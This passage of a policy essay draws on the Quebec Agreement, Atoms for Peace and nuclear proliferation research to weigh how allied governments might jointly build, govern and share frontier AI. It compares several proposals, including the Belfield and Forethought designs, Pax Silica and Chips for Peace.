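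In January 1947, British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had insisted on one with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it", a remark that Lee dates to a meeting in October 1946 and Brown to the January meeting. Bevin's reasons included wounded pride, as he did not want any future foreign secretary to be spoken to the way the American secretary of state had just spoken to him.

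Truman's officials did not tell senior members of Congress's atomic energy committee about the Quebec Agreement until 1947. The legislators learned that the United States needed British consent to use the atomic bomb, and that Britain was getting half the Congo's uranium while the American programme was short of it. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were appalled and wanted both arrangements ended.

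On 7 January 1948 the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on the *modus vivendi*, recorded as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. Britain also gave up much of its uranium stockpile and most of the new ore. In return it received information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, and was released from the commercial concession it had made during the war.

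Arneson judged the uranium arrangements satisfactory for the United States but admitted that the United States shared less information than Britain wanted. Later in 1948, Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner, warned about British work on plutonium and weapons. In *British Plutonium Production*, Bush told the defence secretary that the British had kept to the January arrangements. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who defected to the Soviet Union in 1951, had openly told the committee that Britain planned to build atomic weapons.

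### Britain earns its way back

The first Soviet test in 1949 gave both countries a reason to cooperate more closely, and they began discussing a joint programme. Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 ended what chance the programme had. After returning to office in 1951, Churchill tried to persuade Truman that Britain deserved a share of what it had helped to start, but he got nothing tangible.

On 3 October 1952 Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia. A month later the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device, so Britain was behind again. In July 1954 Churchill's cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Congress loosened the McMahon Act slightly that year, and the two countries signed a limited agreement in 1955.

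The larger change came after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that launched it showed that Soviet missiles might soon reach American cities. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts, and later that month in Washington Eisenhower promised to seek closer collaboration. In November Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design.

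In 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon design information with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July and expanded it in 1959 to cover materials. Lee argues that Britain pursued its independent programme partly to become a useful partner again, and that this eventually worked. Eisenhower made his promise in October 1957, before Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test that November, so Sputnik probably mattered at least as much as the British bomb. But without a weapons programme, Britain would not have met the condition in the new law.

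### Why did Roosevelt's promises not bind?

An American president can make some agreements with other governments on his own authority, but a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Roosevelt used his own authority to keep the agreement secret, but this made his promises depend on his successor and on the goodwill of Congress. Congress can pass a law that conflicts with such an agreement, and American officials then have to follow the law. Britain could hardly object in public without revealing the agreement.

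| Understanding | Form | Who knew in Washington | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Spoken | Roosevelt and perhaps an aide | Officials restricted exchange about six months later |
| Quebec, August 1943 | Secret signed agreement | Roosevelt and a few officials; leaders in Congress from 1947 | Replaced in January 1948 |
| Hyde Park, September 1944 | Secret initialled note | Roosevelt and almost nobody else | Never put into practice |
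| Washington, November 1945 | Short signed memorandum | Truman and senior officials | Governments disagreed about its meaning |
| *Modus vivendi*, January 1948 | Committee minute | The administration and Congress's atomic committee | Limited exchange, within the McMahon Act |
| Mutual Defence Agreement, July 1958 | Published agreement under a law | Congress and the public | Still in force |

There was also a dispute about how long the Quebec Agreement was meant to last. Arneson thought its only purpose was to build the bomb as quickly as possible during the war, and its opening words support him. But Roosevelt and Churchill set no end date for the promises about consent and third parties, and they explicitly addressed postwar commercial benefits. The Hyde Park note would have settled whether collaboration continued if Roosevelt had told his government about it.

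McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that he would never have proposed his act in that form if he had known about the Quebec Agreement. He may have meant it, but it was easy to say to a disappointed ally six years later. When Vandenberg and Hickenlooper found out about the agreement, they demanded an end to Britain's veto. Telling Congress in 1946 might have won Britain an exception for scientific information, but it might equally have ended the veto two years sooner.

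Secrecy also cannot explain why the November 1945 memorandum failed, because Truman had signed it himself. By then the war was over and the United States no longer needed British scientists, while Britain badly needed American engineering. The Americans disliked the arrangement for sharing uranium, but they honoured it until they could negotiate a better one, because Britain had ore they wanted.

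The British government did not publish the Quebec Agreement until 1954, six years after it lapsed. The UK Parliament's treaty register lists it as in force from the day Roosevelt and Churchill signed it.

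## What would a similar agreement among allies on AI contain?

Allies who built frontier AI together would have to settle every issue that the Quebec Agreement covered. The table lists the agreement's five clauses, as Atomic Archive prints them, and gives an illustrative AI version of each.

| Quebec clause | Version for AI | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country will use the bomb against the other | No member will use frontier AI to attack or sabotage another | Whether spying counts, and how a victim could prove who did it |
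| Neither will use it against anyone else without the other's consent | Members must consent to certain uses, training runs or releases | Which ones |
| Neither will give information to others without consent | Members must consent before model weights, algorithmic secrets or sensitive test results leave the alliance | How to bind the companies that own them |
| The US president decides Britain's share of commercial benefits | Members agree on profits, prices and rights to sell products | Why a partner would leave this to one government |
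| A joint committee oversees the work, with full exchange on research and case-by-case exchange on plants | A joint board approves the work and decides what members can see | Whether members get the training methods or only the finished model |

The promise not to attack each other was easy to make in 1943, because nobody could drop an atomic bomb unnoticed. An AI system might work inside an ally's computer networks for months before anyone found it. Allies already spy on each other, so they would probably break a clause that banned espionage. They could more easily keep a narrower promise not to disrupt each other's power grids, elections or weapons.

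The secrecy clause was written for secrets that governments owned. Companies own most AI secrets today, and some publish their model weights. A US president who promised an ally to prevent such releases would need a new law, and American courts might not let that law cover research papers.

Commerce would matter much more than it did in 1943, when Churchill gave up rights in an industry that did not yet exist. AI companies already sell their models around the world. A British prime minister who signed the same clause today would let the American president decide what British companies could sell.

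Groves kept the British out of his factories by distinguishing research from production. That line would be even harder to draw for AI, because a large training run is both an experiment and a production run. A partner who read every research paper but never learned how engineers keep a huge cluster of chips working together for months might still be unable to train a frontier model.

### What would need consent?

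The consent clause is the hardest to adapt to AI. Using a bomb is a single event, so the Combined Policy Committee could record Britain's agreement as one item at a meeting. People use an AI system for millions of tasks, and nobody could seek Britain's consent for each one. The drafters would have to choose a trigger, meaning a defined event that nobody may go ahead with until the partners agree.

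One possible trigger is the start of a large training run, which takes months to plan and fills a data centre, so partners could hardly miss it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP (calculations used in training), about 50 times what GPT-4 took. Partners might enforce this trigger with hardware. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to handing out vetoes. But partners would consent before anyone knew what the model could do, and better training methods would gradually make any fixed threshold too high.

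The agreement could instead require partners' consent to a model's release. Partners would know more by then, because they could see the test results. However, a developer or an army can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the clause would not cover that use.

Requiring consent for certain uses of AI would be closest to the Quebec Agreement. The partners might list a few acts that always need consent, such as an AI-run attack on another country's infrastructure, and leave everything else to each government. But only the government carrying out a secret operation would know it had happened. Allies who want a veto they can enforce should therefore apply it to training runs and the release of weights. They would have to rely largely on trust for everything in between.

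### Two designs for a joint project

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, calls its design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation founded in 1964.

| | Belfield | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and democratic allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and France | Nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others may join later |
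| Voting | The US government decides, after informing or consulting the others | Votes follow investment, with 52 per cent for the United States. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders |
| Location of compute | The United States | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
| Companies | Partners that share the costs and the profits | Contractors that build the AI. They may buy shares but cannot vote |
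| China | Excluded | Invited to join, but not as a founder |

Belfield's preferred model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States led it, and allies received technology, contracts and places in the queue for aircraft partly according to what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. He rejects CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model because its work has little military use.

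His partnership would grow in stages. The governments would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build one cluster in the United States and train one frontier model under strict safety and security rules. If that went well, they would repeat it with better chips every year or two. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. Companies could still legally train their own frontier models, but they would not have the chips to do it.

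Members could use the finished model through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares the second method to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. Unlike fuel, weights can be copied and are not used up, so he would have inspectors monitor the licensed organisations.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. He thinks allies would make the project safer because the US government would have to explain its decisions to them. They would have no vote, but they could object and, if that failed, leave. He also writes that the Manhattan Project gave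 allies no part in decisions. Formally, this is wrong, because Churchill had a veto over using the bomb, which is more formal power than Belfield's allies would have.

Forethought's proposal gives partners more formal power. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the goals it may train into the model, deploying a model and releasing its weights. If all shares counted, the United States and the other founders together would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass them.

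The rule on companies could upset this balance. Suppose companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and the organisation counted only shares that carry votes:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 per cent

The United States would then have two thirds of the votes by itself, but it would still need five of the other eight founders to agree. Counting founders therefore protects the smaller members much better than counting shares. The drafters could fix this easily, and Forethought's proposal describes its design as a work in progress that almost certainly gets some details wrong.

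### What could partners bargain with?

Britain could no longer bargain with its wartime knowledge once the United States had it, but uranium kept its bargaining value because the United States needed more every year. Today's allies could offer a similar mix of things that need to be shared only once and things that are needed continually.

Britain mainly offers people and knowledge. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Britain's best contribution is the AI Security Institute's skill at testing frontier models. An American agency could copy the institute's methods once it had seen them, but new models need new tests, so the institute can remain useful for as long as American companies let it examine their models.

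The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply things that wear out or become obsolete. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the most advanced chips, South Korean firms make the memory used with them, and Japanese firms provide materials and equipment. Belfield notes that for many steps in this chain, only one to three companies worldwide can do the work. By contrast, each of the goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

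This gives those countries bargaining power, but they would find it hard to use. Chips that TSMC had already delivered would keep working, so refusing to supply more would hurt only future American clusters. ASML also depends on American parts. Belfield doubts that Japan or South Korea could hold out if Washington threatened to withdraw its military protection against China.

Allies would do better to negotiate together. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and lists threats they could make, from withholding chipmaking machines to building a rival "Airbus for AGI". Belfield considers a project without the United States a poor second best, but thinks the possibility might persuade Washington to include allies properly. There was little sign of such a coalition in 2026. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that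 Europe weakens its own position by having no common policy on chips. In June, Britain's business secretary did suggest a technology partnership with the European Union (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*), but he modelled it on Britain's agreement with the United States.

### What allies had agreed by late 2026

The largest grouping is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Netherlands at first chose not to sign, but The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed it as a member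 that month. Taiwan takes part without signing. It endorsed the declaration in a separate statement through the offices that stand in for embassies, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

The members have promised each other very little. *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) includes the full declaration, which lists "frontier foundation models" among the areas for partnership. But the signatories only "encourage" joint efforts and "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". They do not agree to train a model together, keep each other's secrets or ask for consent before taking any action.

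On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants went slightly further with the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. They agreed on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and called protecting them "a shared endeavor". They also resolved to set up working groups and have proposed five, including one on security and resilience. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the most control over the chip supply, did not.

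Another Pax Silica statement commits its 35 signatories to favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The governments in Pax Silica are mainly trying to make and sell more AI technology, whereas Roosevelt and Churchill were trying to control who could use atomic technology.

Britain has a closer but no more binding relationship with the United States. In the Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025, the two governments said they intended to fund joint research and have their AI testing institutes share methods and exchange staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the text of the deal, creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can end the deal, with 180 days' notice if they cannot agree on a date.

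Washington did not need to give notice to suspend the deal, because it was to take effect only as the two countries made progress on a wider trade agreement. The United States suspended it in December 2025 because the trade talks were going slowly, as TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported. Officials cautiously resumed work in February, starting with nuclear energy, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. By late October the deal had been only partly revived. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, describes continuing disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and notes that companies had abandoned some of the investments they announced alongside the deal.

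The two countries' defence ministries began a separate partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September 2026. They had published no timetable, budget or list of projects, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The testing institutes have cooperated more concretely by jointly evaluating the Chinese model Kimi K3.

### Could partners restrain the United States?

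An allied project might turn out to be an American project with foreign money. Belfield responds that partners could leave. That threat weakens over time. A partner can withhold its money and chips before the first cluster exists, but the United States may no longer need them once it has a very capable model on its own soil.

Forethought would therefore give partners physical control as well as votes. It proposes encrypting the model weights and, "if technically feasible", dividing them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. This would protect a stored copy quite well, but to run the model, the project has to load readable weights onto chips, and a government that controlled the building might copy them then. Secure areas inside the chips could make that harder, but Belfield wrote in 2024 that few of the most advanced chips had them.

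The lock also does not match the voting rules. Six founders could unlock the weights without the United States, although they could not legally release them without its votes. The United States would surely ask for a lock that the others could not open without it.

If half the compute were in other countries, the United States could not seize all of it at once. Forethought also proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. If any one leader could use a switch alone, a hacker would need to fool only the least careful government. If several leaders had to act together, American officials might have time to disconnect the switches first.

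Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States, partly because spreading them out makes them harder to guard. Spreading them out can also slow training. In an experiment he cites, a small model took about twice as long to train across scattered sites. Partners therefore have to choose between protection from foreign spies and protection from their leading member. Klaus Fuchs's spying on the Manhattan Project shows that the first risk is serious, but a partner that puts its money and chips into a project entirely on American soil has to trust every future president to honor the agreement.

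### Leaving China out

Belfield excludes China because he thinks the risk of espionage would be unacceptable. He argues that an allied project would still frighten China less than an American one, since a president could not easily prepare a surprise attack while keeping a dozen governments informed. The project could also share some safety assessments with China and might later accept inspections.

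This is plausible for surprise attacks. But Chinese leaders might care more about falling permanently behind, and an alliance of every important chip supplier would make that more likely. Belfield concedes that they would probably object to such an alliance, as they do to export controls.

Forethought invites China to buy shares and join under the same rules as other later members. To make this easier, it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, though Taiwan could also join later. This seems a bad bargain, because the founders would give up the country that makes most of the best chips, and China would still be joining an organisation in which the United States could block any decision. Countries that stayed outside and agreed not to train frontier models would get some of the benefits, while those that refused would lose all AI-related trade, which Beijing could easily see as a threat.

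### Making the promises last

American policy towards partners has already changed sharply. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule divided the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were in the middle tier and resented being kept behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, and all three countries later joined Pax Silica, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls a "volte-face". The change helped them, but another president could reverse it just as quickly.

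Ratification would make this harder. The Quebec Agreement had few defenders in either capital because few people knew about it. In 1954 Churchill told the House of Commons that he had addressed a telegram to his War Cabinet, but that the reference to Tube Alloys might have "slipped out". Herbert Morrison, who had been in that Cabinet, answered that nobody had informed it of the agreement (Hansard, 1954). A public treaty, or a law passed by Congress like the one behind the 1958 agreement with Britain, would at least give legislators a reason to defend what they had voted for.

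It would not make the promise permanent. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and President George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002 by giving six months' notice. AI moves so fast that six months could be enough for the departing country to gain a decisive lead. Not every partner would want a permanent agreement, either. Forethought's draft treaty is deliberately temporary, and its members would have to negotiate a lasting one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

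Partners could protect themselves better by making the exchange in stages. The Netherlands might approve each shipment of chipmaking machines only after its own researchers had received access to the latest model. Belfield's plan to build one cluster at a time would suit this, because nobody would have to commit everything at the start. A partner with a data centre at home would also keep it if Washington left the agreement. But it would have little to run there unless it could unlock the model weights, so a partner that negotiates for a data centre should insist on that ability too.

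## Did Atoms for Peace trade benefits for restraint, and could AI do the same?

Countries left out of an allied AI project would need a reason to accept it. Aschenbrenner would offer them a share of the benefits if they gave up any superintelligence projects of their own, and he names Atoms for Peace as one of his models. But in Eisenhower's original 1953 proposal, the countries with nuclear weapons would hand over some of their nuclear material, and the countries that received it would face no conditions. The trade Aschenbrenner has in mind came fifteen years later, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

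### The uranium bank

Eisenhower's *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953) is mostly about the danger of nuclear war. He said the United States had set off 42 test explosions since the first one in 1945, that the Soviet Union now had the bomb too, and that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually learn how to make it.

Eisenhower's proposal took up only a few paragraphs. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to a new International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard this "bank" and allocate the material to peaceful projects in medicine, farming and, above all, electricity for countries short of power.

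Eisenhower hoped the bank would also slow the arms race, because material in the bank could not go into bombs. He wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. For example, if the Soviet Union contributed 100 kilograms and the United States 250, the Soviet Union would lose a larger share of its much smaller stockpile.

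Eisenhower also thought the plan could start without worldwide inspection, the issue that had stalled the Baruch Plan for international control. Contributions would be small at first, and no country would have to prove how much material it had kept. This made the proposal easier to accept, but he did not say what would stop a country from using a reactor, or what it learned from running one, to make a bomb.

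In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that spreading power reactors would also spread material for weapons. Dulles had not understood this and asked his staff, who told him Molotov was right.

### Agreements, reactors and the IAEA

The United States had to change its law before it could share nuclear technology widely, because the McMahon Act had barred most exchange, even with Britain. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the government to export civilian nuclear technology to a country that had signed an agreement for cooperation, usually called a "123 agreement" after section 123 of the Act. The other government had to guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2025) explains that exports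 of reactors, their critical parts and their fuel still require such an agreement, which Congress can review.

Turkey signed the first Atoms for Peace cooperation agreement in June 1955. That month Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor for friendly countries. Scientists use these small reactors for experiments, training and making medical isotopes, not for generating electricity. Under the standard agreement, the United States supplied a few kilograms of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and kept the right to inspect. American officials had therefore considered the risk that the material could be used for weapons, and they limited it mainly by keeping the quantities small.

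By October 1956 the United States had agreements with 37 countries and was negotiating with 14 more (Eisenhower, 1956, *Statement by the President at the Conference on the Statute*). Eisenhower had offered friendly countries 20,000 kilograms of nuclear material, as much as he had set aside for civilian use at home. It is harder to say how many reactors followed, because countries also bought them from Britain, Canada, France and the Soviet Union. As one indication, 41 countries were eligible when the Energy Department began taking back spent American fuel from foreign research reactors in 1996.

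The bank never became a major supplier of nuclear fuel. Eisenhower promised the IAEA 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match whatever other members gave before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. When the agency opened in 1957, governments could already get fuel and reactors directly from the United States, often on better terms, so few needed it as a supplier. It came to work mainly on inspections and technical help.

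The supplier countries also had reasons to deal with customers directly. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly used them to strengthen allies and court the enemies of their enemies, with very little sign that concern about the spread of weapons guided their choices. Eisenhower told the 1956 conference that his government sought neither control nor profit. A year later, his National Security Council wrote that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would help persuade other countries to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections meant to detect any diversion of material to weapons.

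### When did recipients have to accept limits?

The limits came in stages, and most of them came after the technology had spread.

| Year | New rule | What it required of a country receiving civilian technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | US Atomic Energy Act | A promise of peaceful use for whatever the United States supplied |
| 1961 | First IAEA safeguards system | Inspection of smaller reactors that governments had placed under it |
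| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | For members without nuclear weapons, no bombs and safeguards on all nuclear material |
| 1978 | US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act | Safeguards on every nuclear facility, including those from other suppliers |
| 1992 | Nuclear Suppliers Group rule | The same condition from most other suppliers |

Until 1968, a country could run one inspected American reactor and build an uninspected one next door. The United States and the Soviet Union became more worried about this in the 1960s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a forecast by the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973. In 1965, the two superpowers began serious treaty negotiations in Geneva.

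The Non-Proliferation Treaty did trade benefits for restraint. Countries that joined without nuclear weapons promised never to get them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty confirmed their right to civilian technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three had already received civilian nuclear help.

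### The Indian case

Canada agreed in 1956 to build a research reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. It was a version of the large reactor at Chalk River, which had grown out of the wartime project in Montreal. The United States sold India the heavy water for the Trombay reactor, which was named CIRUS, after Canada, India and the United States, and started up in July 1960.

India promised both suppliers that it would use their contributions for peaceful purposes, but neither obtained a right to inspect the reactor. The IAEA did not exist when Canada made its offer, and Homi Bhabha, who ran the Indian programme, strongly opposed outside controls. CIRUS ran on natural uranium, and India learned to make the fuel itself, so the suppliers could not stop the reactor by withholding fuel.

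A research reactor of this size inevitably produces plutonium, but the plutonium must still be separated from the used fuel. By early 1965 India had a plant at Trombay that could do this. An American company had helped design it, using a process that the United States had declassified. American facilities also trained about 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974. India could explain all this as preparation for future power reactors that would run on plutonium, and Bhabha did plan to build them.

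China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and Indian leaders authorised work on a nuclear explosive soon afterwards. The United States in 1970 and Canada in 1971 warned India that they would regard any explosion as a breach of the promise of peaceful use.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device in the Rajasthan desert with plutonium from CIRUS. The government called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The idea had precedents. American engineers had spent years studying how to use nuclear explosives to dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of such explosions. But India's suppliers had told it that they understood its promise of peaceful use to exclude them, and the same device could be used as a weapon.

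Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation within days, but India kept CIRUS and ran it until 2010. The United States had more influence over the power station at Tarapur, because American companies had built it to run on enriched uranium that India had to import. After the 1978 Act, the United States would supply fuel only if India accepted inspections at all its nuclear facilities. India refused, and in 1982 France took over as the supplier.

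India might have built a bomb without this help. It had able physicists and its own uranium, and by 1985 it had built a larger research reactor. CIRUS and the training probably saved it several years, though nobody can say exactly how many. India also waited until 1998 to test again, which suggests that its leaders' choices mattered at least as much as its access to plutonium.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb more widely?

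Political scientists have tried to find out whether India was typical. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements and concluded that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed at them, especially when they faced security threats. He found a higher risk even from apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

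He argues that a government with trained physicists and a reactor can build a bomb more cheaply than one that starts with nothing, so it is more likely to try when a neighbour frightens it. India fits this explanation well.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2010). Kroenig's research attributes the danger to a much narrower kind of help, which he calls "sensitive" assistance, meaning weapon designs and technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. If Kroenig rather than Fuhrmann is right, suppliers can train physicists fairly safely as long as they withhold a few technologies.

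The number of agreements a country signed is also an imprecise measure of the help it received. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. And a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, so the wish for a bomb may lead to the agreement rather than the reverse.

IAEA aid raises the same problem. In a 2014 study of the agency's technical cooperation, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. The fuel cycle includes mining, enrichment, fuel-making and the treatment of used fuel, so this kind of help is closest to what a weapons programme needs. The result is awkward for the agency because the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members such help as a reward for restraint.

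Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looks only at power reactors. He counts 28 countries that built, began building or inherited power reactors and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009, including Japan, Sweden and both Germanys. Five countries started a power programme before pursuing weapons, and of these only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began that pursuit.

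Miller then compared the yearly chance of starting a weapons programme in countries with and without power reactors. The last column is calculated from his percentages.

| Situation, 1954–2000 | Country-years observed | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Programmes this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
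| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

A country-year is one country observed for one year. In the second comparison, the risk is more than twice as high with a power programme, but the higher figure depends on four weapons programmes, out of only about 15 in the whole table. One of the four is Iran, which had stopped work on its power reactor when it began to pursue weapons. In a related test, removing Iran made the result much weaker.

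Countries with power reactors also tend to be rich and industrialised, which makes a bomb easier to build in any case. Miller therefore used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect the odds of an event. In simplified form:

ln(odds of starting a weapons programme) = *a* + *b* × power programme + *c* × other factors

The other factors include income, industry, alliances and recent conflicts. He ran nine versions, and *b* was negative in seven, meaning that power programmes were associated with lower odds. He could not distinguish *b* from zero with the usual 95 per cent confidence in any version.

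After allowing for wealth and industry, the least favourable figure he discusses is that a nuclear power programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by 40 per cent. If a country without a power programme had a 0.20 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, a country with one would have a chance of about 0.28 per cent. Over thirty years, the chances would be roughly 6 and 8 per cent. Industrial capacity had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by about seven.

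Among countries that pursued a bomb, 4 of 9 with a power programme succeeded, compared with 3 of 8 without one. The gap is too small to mean much, though it widens to 50 against about 29 per cent if North Korea, whose power programme barely existed, counts as having one. Miller admits that an effect on such rare events is hard to detect. His results are good evidence against a large effect, but they cannot rule out a modest one.

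Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their titles suggest, because they counted different things. Miller left out research reactors, so his test excludes the plutonium from CIRUS. India is on his list of five because of Tarapur, which did not supply the plutonium for the 1974 explosion.

Miller's explanation of why nuclear power is only weakly linked to bombs matters more for AI than his numbers do. A power programme gives foreign intelligence agencies sites to watch and suppliers to question. It also gives a government something to lose. Thirty-one countries have nuclear power, but only twelve make fuel rods for the most common kind of power reactor, so most rely on imports that suppliers can stop. In the 1970s the United States used such pressure to block or restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Miller thinks these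 policies weakened the connection between nuclear power and bombs. His findings therefore support sharing when conditions are set beforehand, but give little support to asking for them later.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, has proposed the most direct AI version of Eisenhower's policy. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) calls for the United States and its democratic allies to make three commitments and to let most other countries join if they are willing to make them too.

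Members would first regulate frontier AI at home, using common safety standards meant to prevent catastrophes. The members that gain most from AI would then share the benefits, especially with poorer members. Finally, members would jointly keep dangerous systems from countries that refused to join, mainly by controlling chip exports and access to large data centres.

Each commitment is meant to support the others. A country gives something up when it regulates, and the shared benefits compensate it for that. Export controls prevent a non-member from attracting developers with lax rules. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies account for more than 90 per cent of the chip supply chain's value, so a threat of exclusion would be serious.

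If Kenya joined, it would adopt the common rules for frontier systems, but it would give up little because nobody was training one there. In return, it might get cheap access to the best models and help adapting them to Swahili. If it later let a foreign company train a dangerous model in Nairobi without testing it, the other members could cut off Kenya's access to the models and to new chips.

The example also shows a weakness in this kind of trade. Kenya would be promising not to do something it was unlikely to do anyway, so members could secure its promise by offering little, but would gain little safety from it. The countries whose restraint matters most are those that could build a frontier system, and they would want much more than cheap access to someone else's. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same problem, since most of its members had no plans for a bomb, while India, which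 had a serious reason to want one, stayed out.

O'Keefe says his plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI and governments regulate them in good faith, because a government building the system itself may be reluctant to enforce rules against its own project or let foreigners check it. Aschenbrenner wants both a government project and an Atoms for Peace offer, but the project would make the offer harder to believe.

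### What could a country share, and could it take it back?

O'Keefe lists possible benefits, including subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He warns that a recipient might break the agreement and keep whatever it had received. The table shows how far this risk applies to each of the main options.

| Benefit | Could the giver withdraw it? | Would it help the recipient build a rival system? |
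|---|---|---|
| Money | Future payments only | Yes, if the recipient spends it on chips and researchers |
| Access to a model on the developer's computers | Yes, almost immediately | Somewhat, since users can train a weaker copy on its answers |
| Computing time in the giver's data centres | Yes | Only if the giver allows large training runs |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centre | Future deliveries, but not chips already there | Yes, with enough chips and skilled staff |
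| Model weights | No | Yes, because the recipient has the model and can modify it |
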